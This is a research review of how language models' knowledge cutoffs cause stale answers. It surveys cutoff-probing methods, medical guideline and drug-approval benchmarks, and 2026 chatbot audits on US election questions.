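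The researchers ran this test on 13 base models whose training data ended between September 2020 and December 2023. The implied year missed the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The implied year was right for four models, one or two years early for eight and a year late for one. An older method, which looks for the versions of Wikipedia articles that a model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years. The table shows five of the models.

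| Model | Training data ends | Year implied by verb tense | Date from Wikipedia versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

The tense probe is clearly better at finding when the data ended. The Wikipedia method instead measures how old a model's knowledge of Wikipedia is, and 2018 or 2019 may be the right date for that.

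The implied year seems to come directly from the training text. OLMo 2's developers pretrained it in two stages, first on a large general collection and then on a smaller curated one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often "In [year] there" came before each verb in samples of the two collections. The counts implied 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. The models' implied years also rose, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

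The models in this test are small, with 1 to 20 billion parameters, because the probe requires access to a base model's probabilities. People mostly use larger, post-trained models, often with a system message. A three-word prompt also lacks the clues to the date that a real conversation might contain, such as a reference to a recent event.

### A second year, learned separately

When the same researchers asked OLMo 2's base models directly, the models answered with scattered years and low confidence, giving each year a probability of only 4–6%. After post-training, the models assigned 2023 a probability of more than 50%.

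To find out where the answer came from, the researchers repeated the first step of post-training on the 1-billion-parameter model, leaving out every example that contained a number of 1000 or more. The model then consistently gave 2021 instead of 2023. Post-training therefore made the answer consistent even when the examples contained no years, but including years changed the answer. When the researchers instead shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted with them.

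Experiments on the model's internal calculations suggest that it has no single record of the year, even though its verb tense and its direct answer both point to about 2023 after ordinary post-training.

A language model converts each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, which it revises in steps called layers. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the researchers found one component of these lists that controls verb tense. When they copied its value from a prompt about a future year into a prompt about a past year, the predicted verb changed from past to present or future. Copying a randomly chosen component had no such effect. The model seems to look up the tense for a year much as it looks up a country's capital.

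The researchers found no equivalent for the direct question. They switched off small parts of the network in turn and measured how much the predicted year changed. Different parts mattered for "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and the first word of the prompt was often the most influential even when it had nothing to do with time.

This would explain why attempts to change one of the two years usually leave the other where it was. It also means that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the rest of a model's output fits that year. However, the detailed tracing covered only one model, and the search for a common mechanism may have missed one. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that larger models also have an internal reference point in time, which shows up when they compare pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. It is still unknown whether a model uses such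 a reference point when it answers a question about a prime minister.

### Naming the latest prime minister

In an additional test that resembles the prime minister question, van Adrichem and colleagues chose 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics and the most recently appointed British prime minister, and worded each in three ways. They checked whether the answers of four OLMo 2 models were correct as of 2023, when the training data ended.

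The base models named the correct person, place or thing for 4% of the prompts, gave a real but older answer for 81%, and made up an answer for the remaining 15%. The post-trained models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave up-to-date answers to 25%.

The researchers marked the answers against the world of 2023, the year of the cutoff, so the base OLMo 2 models' answers would have been stale even on the last day covered by the training data. These models had only 1 or 7 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably do better. *Set the Clock* (2024), which used 20,000 questions whose answers change over time, reports that Llama 2 also lagged, mostly answering from knowledge of about 2019 although its training data ran to 2022.

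### Old pages in new training data

Cheng and colleagues explained in 2024 how a model's effective cutoff can be years earlier than its stated one. They collected monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted each version.

The test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. If a model gives each fragment that comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if the probability is one in five, its perplexity is 5. The month whose Wikipedia text has the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

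Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, had an effective cutoff of that same month. RedPajama's developers included a copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023.

Most of the old versions of Wikipedia articles came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a crawl from 2023 contains versions from as far back as 2016. A developer who combines several crawls collects these old versions repeatedly, but may add the official current copy only once.

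The deduplication software that developers use to remove repeated text misses many copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers removed every page on Wikipedia's own site from the training data. Copies on other sites remained, and the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was around January 2020, three years before its data ended.

Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's creators deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile had an earlier effective cutoff, because deduplication removed the extra copies that had outweighed the old pages from the web.

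Suppose Adams replaced Clark as prime minister in March 2026, three months before a model's stated cutoff. Most pages in the training data might still name Clark, so the model could answer "Clark" even on the day its data ended. Knowing today's date and the stated cutoff would not reveal the mistake, because the change happened before the cutoff.

The effect is largest for pages that people revise and copy. When Cheng and colleagues tested *New York Times* articles, which mostly stay as first published, the models' perplexity rose in early 2020, when their training crawls ended. The method only shows which version's wording a model predicts best, and a model could predict the 2019 wording best and still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election.

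All these models are old, and developers may have become better at filtering out old pages. This is hard for outsiders to check. Ai2 reports that the team also tried the method on closed models but could not verify the results without seeing the training data.

### Testing models on dated news

Researchers can estimate a closed model's effective cutoff by asking it about events from different dates and finding the date after which its answers get worse. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They selected by hand 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. The final set has about seven questions for each week.

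The researchers told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Another model compared the replies with the correct answers and scored them from 0 to 2. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then looked for dates at which a model's average score dropped abruptly.

The table compares the last of these drops with the developer's stated cutoff and the date each model gave when asked for its cutoff.

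| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model reported | Last drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
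| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The developer's stated cutoff was usually a better guide than the model's own answer. Of the 23 models with a stated cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than their developer did and the other six gave the same date. The errors were often longer than a year. One possible reason is that models learn from text about older chatbots. The answer from gpt-oss-120b was September 2021, which was also the published cutoff of GPT-3.5. A model that relies on its own estimate will tend to hedge too much. Putting the stated cutoff in the system message avoids this.

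Many models also had an earlier, smaller drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. At least thirteen models from nine developers had a drop in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may reflect separate phases of training, but it seems unlikely that nine companies all ended a phase in the same month. The questions may have become harder then, or the web data that the companies share may have changed.

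Newer models on the online leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain still differ in how well they score on events from the last months before their stated cutoffs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a stated cutoff of January 2025 and scored 1.57 on events from November 2024, close to its usual level. Claude Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025. It averaged 1.40 on events from 2024, but scored 0.62 for February 2025 and no higher than 0.46 for any later month.

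This affects how much a model should hedge. If Opus 4.5's knowledge effectively ends in January 2025, that knowledge was ten months old when the model was released in November 2025, rather than three. For an office that changes hands every four years on average, the chance that the model's answer was still right at release falls from 94% to 81%.

Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap for some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data runs through July 2025 but whose reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The company does not always define the cutoff the same way. In its help article on training data, Anthropic gives August 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data, but in its technical overview it gives August 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge and January 2026 as the end of its training data.

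*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge may also extend up to a few months beyond its stated cutoff, and recommends treating the release date as the only firm limit. Even the release date is not a firm limit if the developer later adds news to the system message.

A low score in *LLMLagBench* can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it is cautious about answering. Developers may train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its data includes some of them. After the last drop in its score, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and got most of the rest wrong. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall of notable events around the world, also found that refusals rose near the cutoff. One model, Sabiá-3, declined unusually often even on events before its cutoff.

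Most of the questions in *LLMLagBench* also have no outdated answer for a model to give. One example is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. An exception is the question of when the boxer George Foreman died, to which a model might reply that he is still alive. Pęzik and colleagues warn that the grading model could give this reply a high score, because it was reasonable to believe before March 2025.

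### Matching events to months

A model may remember an event without knowing when it happened, which would make it harder to judge how old its information is. Herel, Bartek and Mikolov (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected 1,150 events from 2022 and 2023. For each event they wrote 24 sentences of the form "It is May 2023 and Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google", one for each month of those two years. They counted a model as correct if it gave the highest probability to the sentence with the right month. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

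The best model, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, chose the right month for 40% of the events and had it among its top three choices for 67%. Smaller models did much worse. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 5%, barely better than guessing. Because size helps so much, these results probably understate what current models can do.

Post-training lowered the scores in every model family that the researchers tested both before and after it. Gemma 2 27B fell from 31% to 18%. Herel and colleagues suggest that post-training weakens detailed knowledge of dates in favour of flexibility. The test may be part of the reason, because it measures the probability a model assigns to a bare sentence. Base models are trained to predict this kind of text, but post-trained models have also been trained to reply to users. A post-trained model might give the right month if a user asked for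 it.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) is mainly about a model trained only on text from before 1913, but it also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's historical timelines, asking what each event was and in which year it took place. Llama did no better on recent events than on older ones, and if anything slightly worse. A wrong answer does not prove that an event was missing from the training data, because a model may have been trained on text about the event and still be unable to recall it.

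Both tests cover events from before the models' training ended. They measure how well a model can date those events, but a model could date every one correctly and still answer as if nothing had happened since its training ended.

### Whether models know what they know

The newest test of whether models can tell where their knowledge ends comes from finance. Analysts often test a model by having it "predict" past share prices, which is meaningless if those prices were in its training data. For *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions.

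In the first task, a model had to pick the right value from three or four options. In the second, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value", so the model had to choose an answer and a claim about its knowledge together. The researchers measured accuracy only on figures that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would succeed on about 27% of these. The researchers estimated each model's effective cutoff from the point at which its accuracy fell towards that level.

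| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claimed to know | Correct when it claimed not to know | Facts after its effective cutoff that it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 78% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that self-reports are unreliable, because GPT-5 correctly answered most of the questions about facts it claimed not to know. This is a serious problem for financial testing but matters less for stale answers, since a model that underestimates its knowledge will hedge more than it needs to but will seldom mislead anyone. The last column is more relevant here because it shows that GPT-5 did not claim to know any facts from after its effective cutoff. That cutoff was in the third quarter of 2024, which matches the one OpenAI states.

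Llama 3.3 70B made the more dangerous mistake of claiming knowledge it lacked. Its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts dated up to the first quarter of 2023. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts, although their accuracy was not far above chance.

Llama's results also show that the effective cutoff depends heavily on the subject. Llama's was mid-2021 for these financial facts and September 2023 for the news questions in *LLMLagBench*, while its developer, Meta, states December 2023. The exact dates also depend partly on the method. When Qian and colleagues changed their threshold for GPT-4o, the gap between the end of its knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six. *HindsightBench* (2026), another test protocol for tasks with dates, measures the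 cutoff on the same task the model will perform, which avoids applying a cutoff from one subject to another.

GPT-5's good result may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Each question in this test named a month and included "I do not know this value" as an option. A model whose knowledge ends in 2024 has a clear reason to choose that option when asked about inflation in March 2026. A user who asks "Who is the prime minister?" gives no date and no such option, so the model has to recognise for itself that the answer may have changed.

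## Benchmarks of drug approvals and changed medical guidance

Unlike most of the news questions in *LLMLagBench*, medical questions often have an outdated answer, because doctors sometimes stop recommending a treatment they recommended for years. A model may have learned the old advice, the new advice or both. Researchers have used these changes in advice to test what a model answers from memory.

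### Settled and recent reversals

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) mainly studies how outdated documents affect a model's answers, but it also tests 12 models on medical questions without any documents. Each question is about medical advice that has been reversed. For example, doctors used to routinely prescribe beta blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, and they used to recommend vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures.

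The researchers compared 33 settled reversals, from years before the models' training, with 87 recent ones, from close to the end of training or later. They used another model to judge whether each answer gave the current advice.

| Model | Correct on settled reversals | Correct on recent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 64% |
| MedGemma 4B | 88% | 68% |
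| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% |
| MedGemma 27B | 100% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 90% |

Every model did worse on the recent reversals. The gap was statistically significant for all but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.

The two sets have no questions in common, so part of the gap may exist because the recent questions are harder. A recent reversal may apply only to some patients, which would make it harder to answer correctly than a settled one with a simple answer found in every textbook. In the beta blocker example, a model has to know that the advice changed and that the change depends on how well the heart pumps. The near-perfect scores on settled reversals show that those questions were easy for these models,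 but not that the recent ones would become equally easy with time.

The two Llama models have the same stated cutoff, but the larger one scored ten percentage points higher on the recent reversals. Their cutoff cannot explain that difference, so some of the smaller model's errors must have another cause, such as weaker recall or reasoning.

The researchers separately tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, which correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject, including medicine. This shows that the questions are answerable, but it doesn't explain why older models failed, because GPT-5.5 is both newer and more capable. A better test would compare two similarly capable models, one trained before the advice changed and one after, on the same questions.

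*LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases from online discussions and also found that they consistently scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs. The later cases are again different from the earlier ones, so they could be harder.

### When the old advice is one of the options

A model may answer a question about a guideline wrongly because it learned the outdated version, or because it learned neither version and guessed. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated these errors in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* by including the outdated advice among the answer options.

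The researchers collected successive versions of guidelines from medical societies and used language models to find places where the advice had changed. This gave them 721 multiple-choice questions. Each had one option from the current guideline, one from an older version, two plausible options that matched neither, and "I don't know". They asked each question with the options in three different orders. The table shows six of the 14 models. For the three OpenAI models, another 9% of replies were invalid.

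| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Neither | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 24% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 54% | 16% | 6% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 2% | 37% |

The strongest models' errors were mostly outdated answers. When GPT-5 chose a wrong option, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. Some of the difference may arise because the outdated option was once real medical advice, which made it more convincing than the invented ones.

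GPT-4o gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 but also far fewer right ones, because it often declined to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about three, GPT-4o scores better. A penalty of that size seems reasonable for medical advice.

The models did worse on newer guidelines, but accuracy declined gradually from older to newer guidelines instead of dropping at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training data because they have had more time to accumulate citations. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect with old copies of Wikipedia articles. A model can therefore give outdated medical advice even when the guidance changed well before its cutoff.

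The questions also stated the year of the current guideline, which gave the models more help than a patient asking what to take would. In a further test, the researchers asked whether a recommendation applied in each year from 2000 to 2026, then asked the same about the recommendation that replaced it. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right time in only 4% of cases. The test is strict, because a few errors among 54 answers can make a case fail. But the result suggests that a model may be able to state a guideline's recommendation correctly but not the years when it applied.

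### Changed conclusions in Cochrane reviews

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested models on systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies of one medical question. The reviews came from Cochrane, an international organization that updates them as new evidence arrives. In 2011, for instance, Cochrane's reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the antibiotics may help, though perhaps only a little.

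The researchers found 512 questions whose conclusion had changed. They asked eight models whether the evidence supported the treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated conclusion between 32% (OLMo 2) and 41% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time.

These figures are weak evidence that the models remembered the old conclusions. Random guessing among the three possible answers would match the outdated one 33% of the time. A model that always replied "not enough information" out of caution would match it 46% of the time, because that was the most common conclusion before the change.

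The models' explanations provide better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that references to outdated research were the most common reason for a wrong answer. The models often cited reviews that were ten or more years old. The researchers also found that OLMo 2's training data, which is public, mentions older Cochrane reviews more often than newer ones.

Most of the 512 changes happened before 2023, when the models' training data ended. Like the guideline test, this one mainly shows how older text can outweigh newer text that was also available for training.

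### Questions about newly approved drugs

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can market it. The FDA also approves the drug's label, which lists the drug's uses, doses and risks. An approval after a model's knowledge cutoff is a clearer test of missing knowledge than a revised guideline, because the training data cannot contain the approval.

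In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,168 questions about the labels of drugs the FDA approved in 2024. When the models could see the four or five possible answers, GPT-4o got 76% right from memory and Llama 3.1 70B got 75%. GPT-4o's score fell to 66% and Llama's to 53% when they had to write an answer before matching it to an option.

These scores may be higher than the models' stated 2023 cutoffs would suggest because a model can answer some label questions even if the label was not in its training data. Researchers usually publish trial results before a drug's approval, and a new drug may share many of its risks with older ones.

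In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced the drugs' names with descriptions and asked the models to identify them. GPT-4o named a matching drug 56% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 24% of the time. The researchers accepted any drug that fitted the description, so some answers may have been older drugs.

The researchers did not ask the same questions about older drugs, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the drugs being new. The questions cover label contents, such as doses and warnings, but not whether the FDA has approved the drug.

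Other evidence about new drugs is older and more limited. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* describes a case in which ChatGPT answered a question about COVID-19 treatment without mentioning Paxlovid, an antiviral that became available in December 2021, three months after ChatGPT's training data ended. Such an answer could contain no errors and still leave the patient unaware of the drug.

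In the University of Miami's *ChatGPT, M.D.?*, doctors rated ChatGPT-3.5's answers about blood cancer at 3.38 out of 5 for general questions and 3.06 for questions about newer therapies. According to OncLive, the study asked only five questions of each kind, and those about newer therapies were also more specialized. These results are not enough to attribute the difference to the model's cutoff.

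### Withdrawals and safety warnings

A model can also recommend a drug that the FDA has since withdrawn or restricted. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Linfield and Parsonnet (2023), in *ChatGPT Conveys Incorrect Information about the FDA’s Antibiotic Boxed Warnings*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 whether common antibiotics had boxed warnings, which the FDA uses for serious or life-threatening risks, and checked its answers against the labels. A wrong answer could come as easily from poor recall of an old warning as from a new warning missing from the training data.

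New warnings may be especially hard for models to learn because people write less about a drug's risks than about its benefits. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) examined 574 drugs and found that Wikipedia mentioned 20% of the diseases they treat but only 10% of the conditions in which patients should not take them. In PubMed, a database of medical research, the figures were 26% and 11%. If a drug has had years of favourable coverage, a warning issued shortly before the cutoff may be only a small part of what a model learns about the drug.

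### What guidelines can stand in for

There seems to be no published benchmark that tests models on whether a drug is approved and compares approvals from before and after their cutoffs. The guideline tests provide some indirect evidence. They show that models give outdated medical advice, that the strongest models' errors tend to be old advice rather than random mistakes, and that models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer.

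A question about a guideline that changed before the cutoff tests whether a model learned the newer version. If a drug was approved after the cutoff, the model couldn't have learned of the approval in training. Without retrieval, it can't reliably give the right answer, so a useful test would measure whether it hedges. Error rates from the guideline tests therefore cannot predict how often models would give a stale answer about such an approval.

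Guidelines also change in different ways. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,709 guideline revisions by type. The largest group, 541, added a recommendation, which is fairly similar to approving a drug. Only 75 removed one, which is the closest parallel to withdrawing a drug. Many of the others adjusted a dose, a threshold or the group of patients concerned, so a model with the old version would still be partly right. An answer about whether a drug is approved, by contrast, is either right or wrong. Zeng and colleagues list drug safety communications and regulatory actions as subjects for future research.

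The closest parallel to a drug approval may be a legal amendment, which can make something lawful or unlawful on a particular day. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models without search on amendments passed after their cutoffs. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, but many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, and guessing would get half of those right. None of its legal reasoning was correct. The models rarely declined to answer or expressed doubt, and in most cases they confidently applied the old law. Models might behave the same way when asked about a drug's approval, but nobody appears to have tested this.

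### Why "not approved" is a risky answer

Suppose a model's training data contains several years of articles that all correctly describe a promising cancer drug as experimental. If the FDA approves the drug a month after the cutoff, the model has many sources for the answer "not approved" and none that contradict it or make the model less confident.

The answer that a drug isn't approved also sounds cautious, so a grader who doesn't check the date could mistake it for a responsible one. A user who reads it has less reason to ask a doctor about the drug than one who reads that the drug is approved, and may give up on a treatment that is already available.

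A question usually gives no clue that its answer has changed. Someone could ask "Has the FDA approved this drug?" the day before approval or the day after. Some questions do give a clue, such as one from Gao and colleagues about the dosage of Kisunla, which the FDA approved in 2024. A question about dosage suggests that doctors already prescribe the drug, so a model with older knowledge should consider that possibility before replying that Kisunla is experimental.

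"Not approved" is also more likely to go out of date than "approved", at least for a drug in late trials, because companies run those trials to obtain approval and most approved drugs stay approved for years. A hedge is therefore more justified when a model's answer is "not approved".

The FDA approves new therapies often enough for a model's knowledge cutoff to matter. *A year in pharmacology* (Aksoyalp, Kayki-Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) lists 59 approved in 2024, including nine cell and gene therapies. At that rate, the FDA would have approved about 20 between Claude Fable 5.2's stated cutoff and its release four months later. A model whose knowledge is sixteen months old would be missing about 79.

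Existing drugs also gain new uses. *Performance of Large Language Models on Medical Oncology Examination Questions* reports 56 FDA cancer approvals a year between late 2017 and late 2022, up from 7.4 a year in the early 2000s. Aksoyalp and colleagues count 17 new cancer therapies in 2024. The figure of 56 is probably much higher because it includes new uses of drugs already on the market.

Suppose, for illustration, that a drug in late trials has an approval rate of 0.5 per year. The chance that it is still unapproved falls to 78% after six months and 51% after sixteen. If wrong answers carry five times the original penalties, the earlier calculation implies that a model should hedge once its knowledge is about seven weeks old. All the models whose release gaps were given earlier had passed that point by the time they were released.

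### An example: Bizengri

Gao and colleagues used Bizengri (zenocutuzumab), a drug for certain lung and pancreatic cancers, as an example of an approval that a model could not have learned about in training. The FDA approved it in December 2024, and Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023. The researchers obtained the drug's approved uses from openFDA, the agency's public data service.

Suppose a user asks a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 with no search tool whether the FDA has approved zenocutuzumab. The table compares three hypothetical replies.

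| Reply | If the user asks in August 2024 | If the user asks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "The FDA has not approved zenocutuzumab." | True | False |
| "As of December 2023, the FDA had not approved zenocutuzumab. It may have done so since, so check the FDA's current records." | True | True |
| "As of today, the FDA has not approved zenocutuzumab." | True | False |

The undated reply was correct until the FDA approved the drug in December 2024 and has been wrong for the two years since. A patient with pancreatic cancer who relied on it in December 2026 might not ask an oncologist about the drug.

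The reply dated December 2023 stays true and tells the patient where to look. In August 2024, the patient would have needed to do little more than a quick check.

The last reply contains a date but is no better than the first, because it attaches today's date to old information. If the model had the current date in its system message and wrote "As of December 2026", the reply would look even more reliable but still be false. A dated answer helps only if the date is no later than the model's cutoff. If Llama 3.1 wrongly placed its cutoff in 2022, "As of 2022, the FDA had not approved zenocutuzumab" would still be true.

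## Audits of chatbots on election questions

The medical benchmarks mostly test what a model remembers, whereas audits test chatbots that people already use, most of which can search the web. The auditors ask the chatbots a fixed list of questions and check the replies against official information. Several organisations did this before the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Elections are a good test of stale answers because the answer to the same question changes every cycle. For example, a registration deadline from 2024 would mislead a voter in 2026.

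### Voting rules in ten states

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten states. They asked each question in June 2026, once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 responses. Five of the 20 questions contained a disputed or misleading claim, for example about voting machines, and the chatbots refuted 91% of these claims in English. The other 15 were ordinary voters' questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?"

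The researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each ordinary question. A language model compared the responses with these answers and flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then graded the responses by hand.

| Grade | Meaning | Share of English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Current, specific and complete | 71% |
| Incomplete | The main point is right, but a voter who followed the answer could still miss a deadline or lose a ballot | 16% |
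| Outdated | Gives an earlier election's details or a recently changed law as current | 6% |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the official information in some other way, for example with an invented requirement | 6% |

Only 55% of the answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the difference between the languages came from incomplete answers.

The "outdated" grade almost exactly matches the definition of a stale answer. The "incomplete" grade also covers hedged answers, so a hedge could lower the grade of an otherwise correct answer.

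These rates are probably higher than the national average, because the researchers chose the states partly for recent changes to their election rules and ongoing court cases. They also asked each question only once per language, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another try.

### Large differences between products

The share of accurate and complete answers varied widely between models in the same audit.

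| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

The researchers queried five of the models through one API service but typed the questions for Muse Spark into Meta's chatbot by hand, so its results are not directly comparable with the rest. A GPT-5.5 response cost about ten times as much as a DeepSeek response.

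A much larger audit also found wide gaps between products. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) announced results from 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group collected the answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

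Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR story from 2 November that reported the accuracy figures. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers had mistakes serious enough that someone relying on them might miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day.

The seven products gave wrong or outdated information 13.9% of the time overall, but this rate describes none of them well. Claude did so one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

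An Anthropic spokesperson objected to the result for Claude, saying that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them similar.

The objection has some merit, because IFPG's API requests may not have included the date, which Anthropic's apps supply. But people who use other companies' products built on the API would get answers under similar conditions.

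OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". The objection seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR's reporters pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for, rather than to IFPG's questions about voting logistics. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

### Voter guides and the figure of 48%

In another audit, *The Washington Post* tested whether chatbots could tell voters what would be on their ballots. It asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. Every voter had a House race on the ballot, so each guide should have named the congressional district.

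Wilkins (2026) misreads the result as "a nearly 48-percent error rate" in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. The *Post*'s reporters, Schaul and Duncan (2026), write in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that 48% of the guides failed to name any district. Of the guides that did name one, 22% named the wrong one.

| Outcome | Share of all guides |
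|---|---|
| Named no district | 48% |
| Named the right district | About 41% |
| Named the wrong district | About 11% |

The difference between leaving out a district and naming the wrong one matters because OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong answer. A guide that leaves out the district is not much use, but it does not lead voters to research candidates they cannot vote for. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes about districts only because they usually named none. Claude and Alexa+ each gave the wrong district for more than one address in five.

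None of the companies that replied to Schaul and Duncan disputed these numbers. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and had stopped Alexa from making voter guides. Google said its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. Those partnerships had not prevented significant errors in the guides.

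It is unclear how many voters rely on such answers. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Wilkins cites a late-October Pew Research Center survey in which the figure was 8% of voters.

### Audits that found fewer errors, and more

The best evidence that chatbots are improving comes from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). In September and October 2025, the nonprofit's researchers collected 497 answers about voter registration and election dates in six states. Factual errors appeared in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, the researchers collected another 402 answers about three of those states and found no factual errors.

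The products may well have improved, but the two rounds are not directly comparable. The researchers added questions in the second round and dropped three states. Around 2 February, Google also began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, which contain no claims of their own that could be wrong.

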